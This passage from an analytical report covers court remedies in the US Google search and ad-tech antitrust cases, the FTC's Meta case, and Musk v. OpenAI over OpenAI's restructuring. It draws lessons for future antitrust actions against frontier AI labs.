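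The Android proposal was weaker. Google would have had to sell Android if competition had not increased substantially after five years, unless it could show that owning Android was not a significant reason for the lack of increase. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that a sale was feasible, and even Chipty agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far".

ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) defends Mehta's refusal to order a breakup and finds that he mostly fitted the remedy to the violation. Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) criticizes Mehta and the judge in Google's advertising case for leaving the company its "dangerous competitive weapons" after finding violations. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

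### Why the payments continued

Mehta was more sympathetic to the payment ban and called the reasons for it sound. The payments gave Google's partners a strong incentive to leave things as they were, and Cue did not dispute that they discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Chipty predicted a ban could move 31% of queries to competitors, but Mehta found her figure too speculative.

He refused the ban mainly because it would probably harm the companies Google pays. If Google could no longer pay, a phone maker might keep it as the default for free, and Google would save billions of dollars while losing few users. The phone maker could instead take money from a company with a weaker search engine. That company would probably pay less, since it would no longer have to outbid Google, and some users would switch back to Google anyway.

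Mozilla feared that losing Google's payments could put its Firefox browser out of business. Samsung warned that it might have to raise prices or remove features, and wireless carriers said the payments helped them subsidize phones. Mehta also relied on the Allcott study, which modeled what would happen if Microsoft's Bing became the default in all desktop browsers. In the model, Google's market share fell significantly, but many users got a search engine they liked less.

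The companies that gave this evidence had a lot of money at stake, and Mehta admitted that he could not say with certainty which of the harms would occur. He thought the risk was "far from small" and reason enough to refuse. He also accepted that the payments might make his other orders less effective. In effect, he gave up some competition to protect companies that Google had been paying under the illegal contracts.

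This reasoning could help a frontier lab. Suppose a lab became the main source of income for a large group of app developers by paying them to use only its models. A judge who followed Mehta might ban the exclusive terms but let the payments continue, because the developers could not survive without them. This argument would work even if the public didn't depend on the lab's product, as long as other businesses depended on its money.

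Mehta said he would reconsider a ban on Google's payments for distribution, or a milder restriction, if his other orders did not substantially restore competition. One milder option was to let Google pay for distribution but not for default placement. The plaintiffs had not proposed this as an alternative, so he had little evidence about its effects.

### How generative AI affected the ruling

The rise of chatbots made Mehta more comfortable leaving the payments in place. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described internet search as the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley investors. By the second, AI companies were raising enormous sums to build products that might replace some searches, and OpenAI had just announced another $40 billion in funding. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years,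 perhaps because of chatbots. Mehta hoped that companies with this much money could bid for default positions if they had better products. He was also reluctant to put Google at a disadvantage in a field he considered highly competitive.

Yet earlier in the same opinion, Mehta had rejected Google's related argument that AI had already made search more competitive and that a ban on exclusive contracts would therefore be enough. He answered that Microsoft had put AI into Bing without winning any new default positions or, as far as he knew, any market share. Neeva, an AI-based search company, had left the market because it could not get enough distribution. Google's AI-written summaries, AI Overviews, had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2%.

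Mehta thought AI had changed too little to excuse Google from sharing data, but might soon change enough to make its payments for defaults tolerable. These positions are compatible because the first is about the present, but the second depends on a prediction. The California Lawyers Association wrote that Mehta "appears to have faith" in an AI revolution. It added that many people found it jarring that Google could keep making the payments after he had ruled that they harmed competition.

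Critics can also argue that AI is extending Google's power, although Mehta had expected AI to threaten it. When he ruled, Google's chatbot, Gemini, seemed to be far behind ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. Google estimated that in March 2025 Gemini received roughly 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Gemini has grown quickly since then.

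Gemini's success is consistent with Mehta's reasoning if people choose it on its merits. He expected Google to face well-funded competitors in AI, not to fail at it. He also applied the contract rules to Gemini so that Google could not repeat what it had done in search. User numbers alone don't show why people use Gemini, because they count people who sought it out together with people who found it already installed on a phone. It would be more useful to know whether AI companies are winning default positions that Google wants, and whether Google's share of ordinary searches is falling.

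Almost any frontier lab could ask a court for similar restraint, because new models appear every few months and investors keep funding rivals. Before accepting that argument, a judge should ask whether those rivals can reach customers through the channel the defendant closed.

### What the final judgment requires

The parties could not agree on how to turn the September ruling into an order, so Mehta settled the wording himself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025. The judgment lets Google keep paying to be the default but bars it from requiring phone makers or carriers to refuse competing search engines, browsers or AI products. Google also may not require partners to take Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to license another app, such as its Play Store.

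Contracts for placing these products must end within a year. Google wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without penalty. Mehta rejected that proposal in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued with the judgment. He wrote that partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, and that with a fixed end date competitors would know when to prepare a bid.

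Google also asked for looser rules on Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in chatbots. Its proposal would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker unless the phone also came with Gemini. Mehta rejected this as a repeat of the same tactics with a new product. The judgment covers any Google AI product for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function, so it includes a general chatbot but not a photo-editing tool. It also covers sister companies that control those products. Mehta wanted to include Google DeepMind, the group's AI lab, so that Google's parent company could not escape the order by reorganizing.

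The data-sharing orders address the advantage Google gained from handling so many queries. A qualified competitor can get a list of the web addresses in Google's search index, its database of web pages. The list shows when Google first saw and last visited each page, which pages it considers duplicates, and a spam score. The competitor still has to collect and rank the pages itself. Google must also share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its internal search models, GLUE and RankEmbed. It may charge only the marginal cost of supplying the data, and it does not have to reveal its algorithms or ranking signals.

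To qualify for the data, a company must meet data-security standards, accept audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. It must requalify every year. The plaintiffs called this red tape, but Mehta worried that a company might obtain the data and then abandon its plan to compete. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble qualifying.

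Google must also offer competitors its search results and search ads under five-year licenses, an arrangement called syndication. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its annual US queries. The cap then falls, to push the competitor to develop its own search technology. This could be valuable to OpenAI, which once asked Google for search results to support its chatbot's answers, but Google refused. However, the order covers only queries from human users. That may limit its value to AI companies, because a chatbot can run several searches of its own to answer one question.

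Mehta refused to make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine, partly because he saw no evidence that such screens increase competition. He also rejected general bans on retaliating against partners and on evading the judgment as too vague under Rule 65. The judgment lasts six years from its effective date in February 2026, unless Mehta extends it or both sides agree that it is no longer necessary. For four years after it expires, the plaintiffs can bring evidence of earlier violations and ask for at least four more years of compliance.

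### Who sits on the technical committee, and what it can do

Many of these duties require engineering judgment, so Mehta provided for a technical committee of five experts. The federal government, the group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. The federal government's choice chairs the committee. Google pays the members and their staff, and the court can punish it for not paying promptly. Google objected that it would effectively choose only one member. Mehta replied that the committee's job is to help the government enforce the judgment, so it does not have to be neutral.

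Committee members can interview Google's employees, copy documents, visit its buildings, and examine its systems, source code and algorithms. They also advise on which competitors qualify, how often Google should share user data and how fast the syndication cap should fall, but the plaintiffs or the judge makes the decisions.

The committee resembles Microsoft's, with some important changes:

| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
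|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Ban on working for the company or a competitor | One year before joining and two years after leaving | Six months before joining and one year after leaving, unless the court makes an exception |
| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Findings as evidence of a violation | Not allowed | Allowed in proceedings to enforce the judgment |

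The rule on evidence gives the Google committee more influence. But nobody can force its members to testify, so Google may be unable to cross-examine them.

A competitor can complain to Google's compliance officer, a Google employee, and the company then has 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. The competitor can also go to the committee, which investigates, hears Google's side and proposes a solution. If that fails, the plaintiffs can ask Mehta to enforce the judgment. Google can ask him to review any recommendation about what the judgment requires. Courthouse News reported that Mehta was wary of settling minor disputes but would hear significant objections.

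### The first year of implementation

The technical committee relies on confidential information from Google's competitors, and Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee considered when it made a recommendation. In an order of May 29, 2026, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave Google only the information the committee had relied on, with a right to request more. He was concerned that competitors would otherwise withhold information.

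The business plans that competitors submit to qualify are especially sensitive. The Colorado group wanted to keep them even from Google's outside lawyers unless Mehta ordered otherwise. He chose the federal government's less restrictive proposal, which gives Google access if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object. A committee overseeing a frontier lab would face the same difficulty, because the people who know most about the lab's conduct would often be competitors with their own secrets.

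In *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (2026), Arnao, Chen and other researchers and industry experts recommend that the committee operate like a small technical organization, with engineers who have hands-on experience and specialists in privacy, business and law. They want it to have a predictable annual budget, because seeking approval for each expense could cause delays. The judgment gives the committee less independence than they recommend, since the plaintiffs must approve new staff and Google can challenge individual costs.

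The blueprint also recommends testing Google's systems before they go into use, tracking how long competitors wait for access, and treating any dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a probable problem. Based on European cases, it warns that Google may obey the wording of an order while choosing designs that give competitors little help. It also calls for strong protection against retaliation, although Mehta had declined to put a general ban on retaliation in the judgment.

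The contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company, so the blueprint is not neutral. Its advice on staffing is still persuasive. Microsoft's documentation fell years behind schedule even though the judge considered the company cooperative, and Google may be less cooperative.

Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October 2026 Google accused the Justice Department and the states of seeking unreasonable measures that Mehta had never intended. Some dispute over the scope of the remedies was almost inevitable, because the judgment had left the privacy safeguards, the license terms and the frequency of data sharing for later. This meant Mehta did not have to decide them without expert advice, but it also gave Google another chance to contest each one.

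### The appeal

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google did not ask for a stay of the preparatory work, so the parties could set up the committee during the appeals. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026. Even on that schedule, a decision is unlikely before 2027.

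Google is trying to overturn the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company's argument that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Mehta agreed that Google had the best search engine, but he also found that its partners' contracts were rarely subject to real competition. If the appeals court sides with Google on this point, the entire remedy will be overturned along with the verdict.

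Google has also fought the parts of the remedy that help AI companies. It told Mehta that AI products lay outside the markets at issue and had nothing to do with the violation. The objection has some force, because the plaintiffs sued two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the illegal contracts were about search engines. Mehta answered that chatbots now do some of the same work as search engines. He relied on the Microsoft case, where the courts let the remedy cover newer technologies that could play the same role as the software Microsoft had attacked. If the D.C. Circuit narrows that principle, judges will find it harder to write orders that stay useful as AI products change.

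The federal government and the states have asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that, without a ban on these payments, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Press accounts have disagreed about whether the cross-appeals also seek the sale of Chrome.

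Mehta's December opinion may have given the plaintiffs a useful argument. Google had complained that the one-year limit on contracts would regulate its partners, who were not defendants. Mehta replied by quoting the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *United States v. du Pont*, which requires courts to order effective relief "whatever the adverse effect of such a decree on private interests." Three months earlier, though, he had refused the payment ban largely because of its effect on those same partners.

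Google can respond that Mehta was also worried about consumers, who might have faced higher prices and worse products. In an older case, the Supreme Court told judges to injure the general public as little as possible, and appeals courts usually give trial judges a lot of freedom to choose a remedy. But if the D.C. Circuit decides that harm to a monopolist's business partners cannot justify withholding an effective remedy, frontier labs would lose one of their better arguments based on other companies' dependence on them. They could still argue that an order would hurt the public.

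## Google advertising technology: why a second judge refused a forced sale in 2026

Google also lost an antitrust case in Virginia, over the software that sells ads on ordinary websites. When someone opens a news page, a publisher ad server picks the ad for each space, and an ad exchange runs instant auctions for the space among advertisers. Google owns the dominant ad server, DFP (DoubleClick for Publishers), and the dominant exchange, AdX. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken antitrust law by monopolizing both markets and by tying the two products together, so that publishers needed DFP to get full access to AdX.

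The Justice Department and 17 states asked Judge Brinkema to put the two products under different owners. This tested whether a forced sale was feasible more directly than the Chrome dispute did, because the link between the products was part of the violation. Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her opinion two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes the opinion as calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed".

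### The government's staged plan

The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would have made Google sell AdX and publish the code that DFP uses to choose the winning ad. An independent administrator would have run that code as an open-source project. If a court-appointed monitor later found it necessary, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP, to a different buyer. Meanwhile, Google would have paid half of certain revenues into an escrow account held jointly with the monitor.

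The table shows the main deadlines, before any extensions.

| Time after the judgment | Step |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Google finishes preparing the documents that buyers need to examine AdX. |
| About 6 months | Google identifies the AdX source code and every Google system that it relies on. |
| About 1 year | Google signs a contract of sale, or a trustee takes over the process. |
| About 15 months | The buyer becomes the owner of AdX. |
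| About 2½ years | AdX has moved to the buyer's computers, and Google has published the auction code. |
| About 4½ to 6½ years | The monitor decides whether Google must sell the rest of DFP. |

Press accounts differ on how long the government wanted the judgment to last. PPC Land (2026) gives ten years, while *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) gives fifteen. The government proposed ten years of supervision and another five before the judgment expired. Most of the restrictions on Google would have ended after the first ten years.

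### How long a separation would take

A software expert testified that publishing the auction code would take 24 months and building the tools publishers needed to move their data out of DFP would take 18.

Google argued that it could not separate AdX from the rest of its advertising software because the products were too tightly integrated. In its post-trial brief, Google pointed out that the plaintiffs' lead technical expert had admitted that the company's engineers understood the products better than he did.

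The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2025) said that Google employees outside the legal department had been studying since at least 2020 whether the company could sell DFP or AdX. According to PPC Land, internal documents that emerged at trial showed that Google had modeled shutting AdX down and publishing DFP's auction code. These studies undercut the claim that Google could not run its business without AdX. They are weaker evidence that another company could run AdX, because shutting down a product doesn't require making it work elsewhere.

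According to Montoya, Brinkema concluded that a breakup would be too complex and too much work for Google. The amount of work is a poor reason on its own, because a company can make its products harder to separate by integrating them further, and may do so partly in anticipation of a lawsuit. Complexity matters more when it would make the product fail for customers. A plaintiff suing a frontier lab should therefore ask early for any internal study of spinning off a product or moving it to another company's computers, because the lab's engineers would probably have written it before they had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

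### The missing buyer

The plaintiffs had no committed buyer for AdX, and Brinkema counted this against the plan. Some companies testified that they were interested but could not commit until they had examined the business. During the trial, Brinkema had also pointed out that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*.

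It was hard for the plaintiffs to find a committed buyer before the judgment. Serious buyers want to see contracts, costs and code before they make an offer, and under the plan Google would have started preparing that material only after the judgment. If courts expect a committed buyer before they order a sale, the defendant can block the sale by withholding its records. A judge could avoid this by first ordering the company to show its records to bidders, then deciding on the sale once there are real offers.

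The buyer had to be independent of Google, able to compete, and acceptable to the plaintiffs "in their sole discretion". The lack of a named buyer was more than a procedural problem, because Brinkema could not judge whether publishers would be better off with an unknown owner.

AT&T avoided the problem by giving its shareholders shares in the new companies. Google's parent could in principle have spun off AdX in the same way, but the plaintiffs proposed only a sale. A spun-off AdX would have needed computing from Google for a while. The plaintiffs' plan already required Google to supply it for at least five years, at a cost-based fee, if the buyer wanted it.

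A frontier lab would be even harder to sell. Most companies with the money and computers to run one are already competing AI developers or large cloud providers, so a sale could replace one competition problem with another. A foreign buyer would raise security concerns. A spin-off would avoid the problem of finding a suitable buyer, but a new company that had to spend more on computing than it earned would need outside investors from its first day, and a judge would want evidence that they existed.

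### The publishers who depended on Google

Google's lawyers warned that a sale would go well beyond the violation. Brinkema's findings covered display ads on the open web, but AdX and DFP also handle ads in videos and mobile apps, where no court had found that Google held illegal power. The lawyers also said that 92% of publishers got the product for free and that a new owner might start charging or provide worse service.

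The free product was presumably DFP, since Google keeps roughly a fifth of what advertisers spend through AdX. If so, that warning applied mainly to the last stage of the plan, which might never have happened. The plaintiffs also tried to limit disruption during the AdX sale. If the buyer asked, Google would have had to keep operating AdX until the move was complete and then help customers switch for up to a year, or two years if the trustee agreed.

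The judge in the search case had refused to ban Google's default payments partly because Apple, Mozilla and others said a ban would hurt them. In the Virginia case, many of the businesses that depended on Google supported the government. News publishers were key government witnesses, and some publishers said after the ruling that Brinkema should have gone further. The difference is largely because publishers had been paying Google, while Apple and Mozilla had been receiving money from it.

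A company's claim that its customers would suffer is weak evidence when the customers can speak for themselves. If a frontier lab made the same argument, a judge could ask a sample of its business customers how long they would need to adapt and whether they would accept the disruption in return for more choice. Their answers would not be conclusive, because small customers may not know how a sale would affect them, but they would be more useful than the lab's prediction.

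### Whether a sale fits a tying case

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Google argued that no US court had ever forced a sale to remedy tying. Brinkema agreed that courts do not use forced sales in tying cases.

The usual remedy for tying is to ban it, so that customers can take either product without the other, even if one company owns both. But Brinkema had also held Google liable for monopolizing both markets, and a ban on tying does not necessarily end a monopoly that the tie helped to build. The Department of Justice (2026) stressed that she had accepted ending the monopolies as a proper aim of the remedy. She evidently thought conduct rules could achieve it.

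Google had bought parts of this business, including DoubleClick, and that might have given the plaintiffs a better argument than they had against Microsoft. But Brinkema had declined in 2025 to find the DoubleClick and Admeld purchases anticompetitive, so the plaintiffs had no unlawful merger to reverse.

Brinkema's reasoning on tying could protect frontier labs more often than any of her other reasons. Suppose a cloud company rents its fastest chips only to customers who also use its own AI model. A judge who followed her would order the company to rent the chips separately and let it keep both businesses. That would probably be the right first order. But if the tie had already given the company a monopoly in AI models, the judge would need to ask whether competitors could still catch up once the tie ended.

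### A market that AI may change

Brinkema wrote that AI had not yet changed advertising technology as much as search. But she worried that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup, and that AI might threaten the stability and growth of open-web display advertising.

In the search case, AI companies were possible new competitors for Google. In advertising technology, the main danger they pose is that people will get answers from chatbots and visit fewer websites, leaving less ad space to sell. Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites and apps fell 4% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, which PPC Land attributes to shifts in traffic. The prospect of disruption is a fair reason not to spend years dividing a business that may soon matter less, but it is not evidence that competition will return. A shrinking market can still have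 a monopolist, and publishers with fewer readers may be less able to bargain with it.

A frontier lab could make the same argument. Digiday objects that if a market changes too fast to predict three years ahead, it also changes too fast for a monitor to police. That is partly right, because conduct rules need a monitor who notices when products change and a judge willing to act within months. But a judge can amend those rules later, while a completed sale is very hard to reverse.

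### Delay by appeal

At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema asked how she could enforce a sale while Google appealed. Digiday predicted that a court would almost certainly stay such an order, possibly for years, whereas conduct rules could start to take effect within a year, even during an appeal. A stay would have been likely because a completed sale is nearly impossible to undo if the defendant wins the appeal.

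Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months. If Brinkema had entered a judgment at the end of 2026 and a stay had stopped all work on the sale, a buyer would have taken ownership between late 2029 and late 2030. She expects the conduct rules to be in place within 15 months, or by early 2028 from the same starting date. On these assumptions, the conduct rules would take effect at least a year and a half sooner than a sale. Most of the difference comes from the appeal, since under the plaintiffs' timetable the sale would also have closed after about 15 months.

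But Brinkema could have ordered both a sale and conduct rules, as the plaintiffs asked. Their plan included many conduct rules that would have applied from an early stage, so she could have started those immediately and let the sale wait for the appeal. Meanwhile, Google could have prepared documents and identified code, as it did preparatory work during the appeal in the search case. The likelihood of a stay shows only that a sale cannot be the sole remedy.

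If the judge had ordered both, publishers would have spent years not knowing who would own AdX, and some of the engineering might have gone to waste. But refusing a sale because of delay rewards companies that can afford long appeals. A judge could reduce the delay by asking the appeals court to hear the case quickly, or by making the company bear some of the burden of waiting.

### The escrow

Under the government's escrow proposal, Google would have paid into escrow half of its net revenues from AdX, from the day of the liability ruling until the sale of AdX closed. It would also have paid in half of its net revenues from DFP until the monitor decided against selling DFP or a sale closed. The monitor could have spent the money on running the open-source auction and on publishers' costs of switching to another ad server, and the court could have approved other remedial uses. Any money left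 after ten years would have gone to the US Treasury.

Brinkema's short order of September 2 did not list the escrow among the proposals she rejected, but it was probably not adopted, because much of its design depended on those proposals. There was no longer an open-source auction to fund, and without a sale of AdX, its payments had no end date. Publishers can still seek damages in their own suits, which don't depend on who owns AdX.

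The idea deserves more attention in AI cases. The plaintiffs defined net revenues as revenue minus variable costs, so Google could not have deducted its fixed costs. Under that formula, a frontier lab that had spent billions on training could owe money even if it had never made an overall profit, as long as each month's sales exceeded the cost of serving customers. If customers stayed with the lab because retesting their software on another model was too expensive, the money could pay for the retesting.

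A lab would argue that the formula exceeds the net-profit limit in *Liu v. SEC* because it leaves out training costs. *Liu* also requires that the money be for victims. The switching fund fits that requirement reasonably well because it benefits customers whom the violation harmed, but sending the remainder to the Treasury fits it less well.

### What Google has to do instead

Brinkema accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, with changes. AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers and to Prebid, an open-source system that many publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. DFP must work with Prebid too. AdWords, Google's main buying tool for advertisers, may not favor Google's own products when it bids. Google must also give publishers data on winning and losing bids and document how DFP picks the winner.

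The rules apply worldwide for six years, with a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee. They do not impose data-sharing or connection duties on DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. The Justice Department says its lawyers' work at trial led Google to offer several of these terms, including the rule on AdWords. The department has an interest in presenting the result as a victory, but Google did change some practices before any order. In December 2025, Google dropped pricing rules that had stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers.

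The parties filed a draft judgment on October 2, 2026, with their disagreements in square brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they still disputed the deadlines, the monitor's authority and rights to data. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. Google also left out the plaintiffs' entire enforcement section, which it considered unnecessary. Brinkema had not signed a judgment by October 6.

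Both sides may appeal. In *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025), Google said it would challenge the finding against its publisher tools. The Justice Department has left open an appeal of the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. An appeal would go to the Fourth Circuit, while the search case is before the D.C. Circuit, so the two courts could set different standards for a forced sale.

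### The case against Meta never reached a remedy

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the federal antitrust agencies as "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies. The third loss was the Federal Trade Commission's case to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube, so he did not have to decide on a remedy.

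The score is accurate but slightly overstates how hostile judges have been to breakups. Only the two Google judges found a violation and then refused a sale. The Meta case might have been a better test of a forced sale in one respect, because Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp as existing companies.

It also shows that a changing market can help a defendant before the court considers a remedy. The agency sued in 2020, when TikTok was a smaller competitor. A plaintiff who sues a frontier lab over its power in today's market may have to prove, several years later, that the lab still has that power.

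### Whether conduct rules can end the monopoly

Critics think Google will keep its monopoly because it still owns both products and has the same reasons to favor them. The Current reported that Justice Department lawyer Matthew Huppert had predicted Google would "test boundaries every step of the way" under conduct rules. The plaintiffs also offered evidence that Google had replaced abandoned tactics with new ones and violated remedies that foreign authorities had ordered. According to Montoya, Brinkema downplayed this evidence and reasoned that courts do not order sales to obtain "certainty" that a company will have no incentive to break the law again.

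The European Commission gave Google's record more weight. It fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favoring its own advertising services, and concluded that conduct remedies would not be enough because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Commission thought only a partial sale would work. Google rejected a sale and offered product changes instead.

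Supporters of the ruling can reply that an imperfect rule in 2028 may help publishers more than a sale in 2030. According to Google's brief, the plaintiffs' lead economist agreed under questioning from Brinkema that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well designed and enforced. That concession is significant, but it holds only if the rules are enforced.

Rajeev Goel, who runs the competing exchange PubMatic, wrote that a connection "does not, by itself, create meaningful choice". *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX* (Rijo, 2026) lists his conditions: comparable terms, bids that arrive in time, usable information, and no penalty for publishers who switch. PubMatic is suing Google for damages, so it has a stake in doubting the remedy, but a monitor could check most of these conditions. For example, the data would show whether AdX bids regularly reached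 other ad servers later than they reached DFP.

Retaliation is harder to measure. Brinkema rejected almost all of the proposed rules against it, even though the monitor will need information from companies that depend on Google. Teads, an advertising company that sued Google in August 2026, told its investors that suing its largest partner carried a risk of retaliation. Business customers of a frontier lab would face the same risk if they reported it for breaking a court order, since the lab could raise their prices or limit their access to its newest model. A judge who relies on conduct rules because those customers cannot easily leave should at least protect those who complain from retaliation.

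## Musk v. OpenAI: the attempt to undo an AI lab's restructuring

In the Google cases, the government wanted to split a company, while Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to reverse a change in the ownership and control of OpenAI. By then, the change had taken effect and investors had put more money into the new company. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. No court has decided whether the restructuring was lawful or whether a judge could have undone it.

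### The nonprofit and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in 2018. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

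In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would have run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The deal, which closed on October 28, 2025, is called a recapitalization because it replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. Microsoft received 27% of the new company (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025).

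The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and other advocates who had opposed the change.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds |
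| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19%, no caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, no caps |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

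### The deal closed before the trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. On November 29 of that year, he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because Musk had not met the demanding standard for an injunction, but she offered an expedited trial. The parties agreed to hold it in the spring of 2026.

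Nothing stopped OpenAI from completing the deal in the meantime. In September 2025, it disclosed that a revised version would close shortly. Musk neither tried to block that version nor amended his complaint after it closed. When the trial began in late April 2026, the new structure was six months old. OpenAI had also raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which reports that the company filed for a stock-market listing in June.

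An early trial protects a plaintiff only if it comes before the event he wants to prevent. A judge who thinks the case too uncertain for an injunction could still order the company to give several weeks' notice before completing the transaction, so that the plaintiff can ask for an injunction again. She could also make the company warn new investors in writing that a later ruling might change their rights. Both orders would burden the company far less than a ban.

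### How Musk's demands changed

In January 2026, Musk told the court that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to disgorge the gains they had made from his donations. The Decoder (2026) put the claim at $134 billion, while *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put it at $150 billion.

Musk's expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share. He then multiplied the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. With the October 2025 figures, for example, a 26% stake in a $500 billion business is worth $130 billion. Crediting Musk with half of that gives $65 billion, about 1,700 times what he donated.

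Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of Wazzan's figures, and his last step is obviously weak. Early money can matter greatly to a new organization, but later investors supplied billions of dollars and thousands of employees built the products. There is no accepted way to divide the resulting value among them. The federal limits on disgorgement in *Liu* come from a securities statute and did not directly govern Musk's claims, but they reflect a similar concern about taking more than the wrong produced.

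Wazzan testified that all the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit. Under his method, the charity would therefore have had to pay Musk, a donor, a large part of its assets in a suit about the misuse of those assets.

On April 7, less than three weeks before trial, Musk filed an amended notice that dropped the payment to himself. He now asked the judge to:

- return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
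- remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, as officers
- hold the nonprofit and the company to OpenAI's original commitments, with future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals under the court's continuing supervision
- unwind the October 2025 recapitalization

In its April 10 response, OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" and asked the judge to exclude all of it. It objected partly on grounds of fairness, saying that Musk had not pleaded these remedies, that the exchange of evidence was over, and that no expert had calculated what anyone other than the nonprofit had gained. OpenAI also quoted one of Musk's lawyers, who had told the judge in March, "So we are where we are with the status of OpenAI." Musk's own expert on nonprofits had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings,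 not the 2025 transaction.

### Who may sue for the nonprofit

OpenAI's most serious objection was about standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed Musk's derivative claims, which sought to recover money for the nonprofit instead of for himself, in 2025 because he had no standing to sue on its behalf. Musk could go to trial only on his own claims, such as breach of a charitable trust that he said his donations had created.

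This left Musk without a good way to ask for the money. He could ask for it himself, which meant asking a charity to pay a billionaire, or on the charity's behalf, which meant bringing the kind of claim that the judge had dismissed.

The request to remove Altman from the board faced a similar obstacle. OpenAI cited a California statute that lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. Musk had left the board years earlier. He had tried to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name, but California refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

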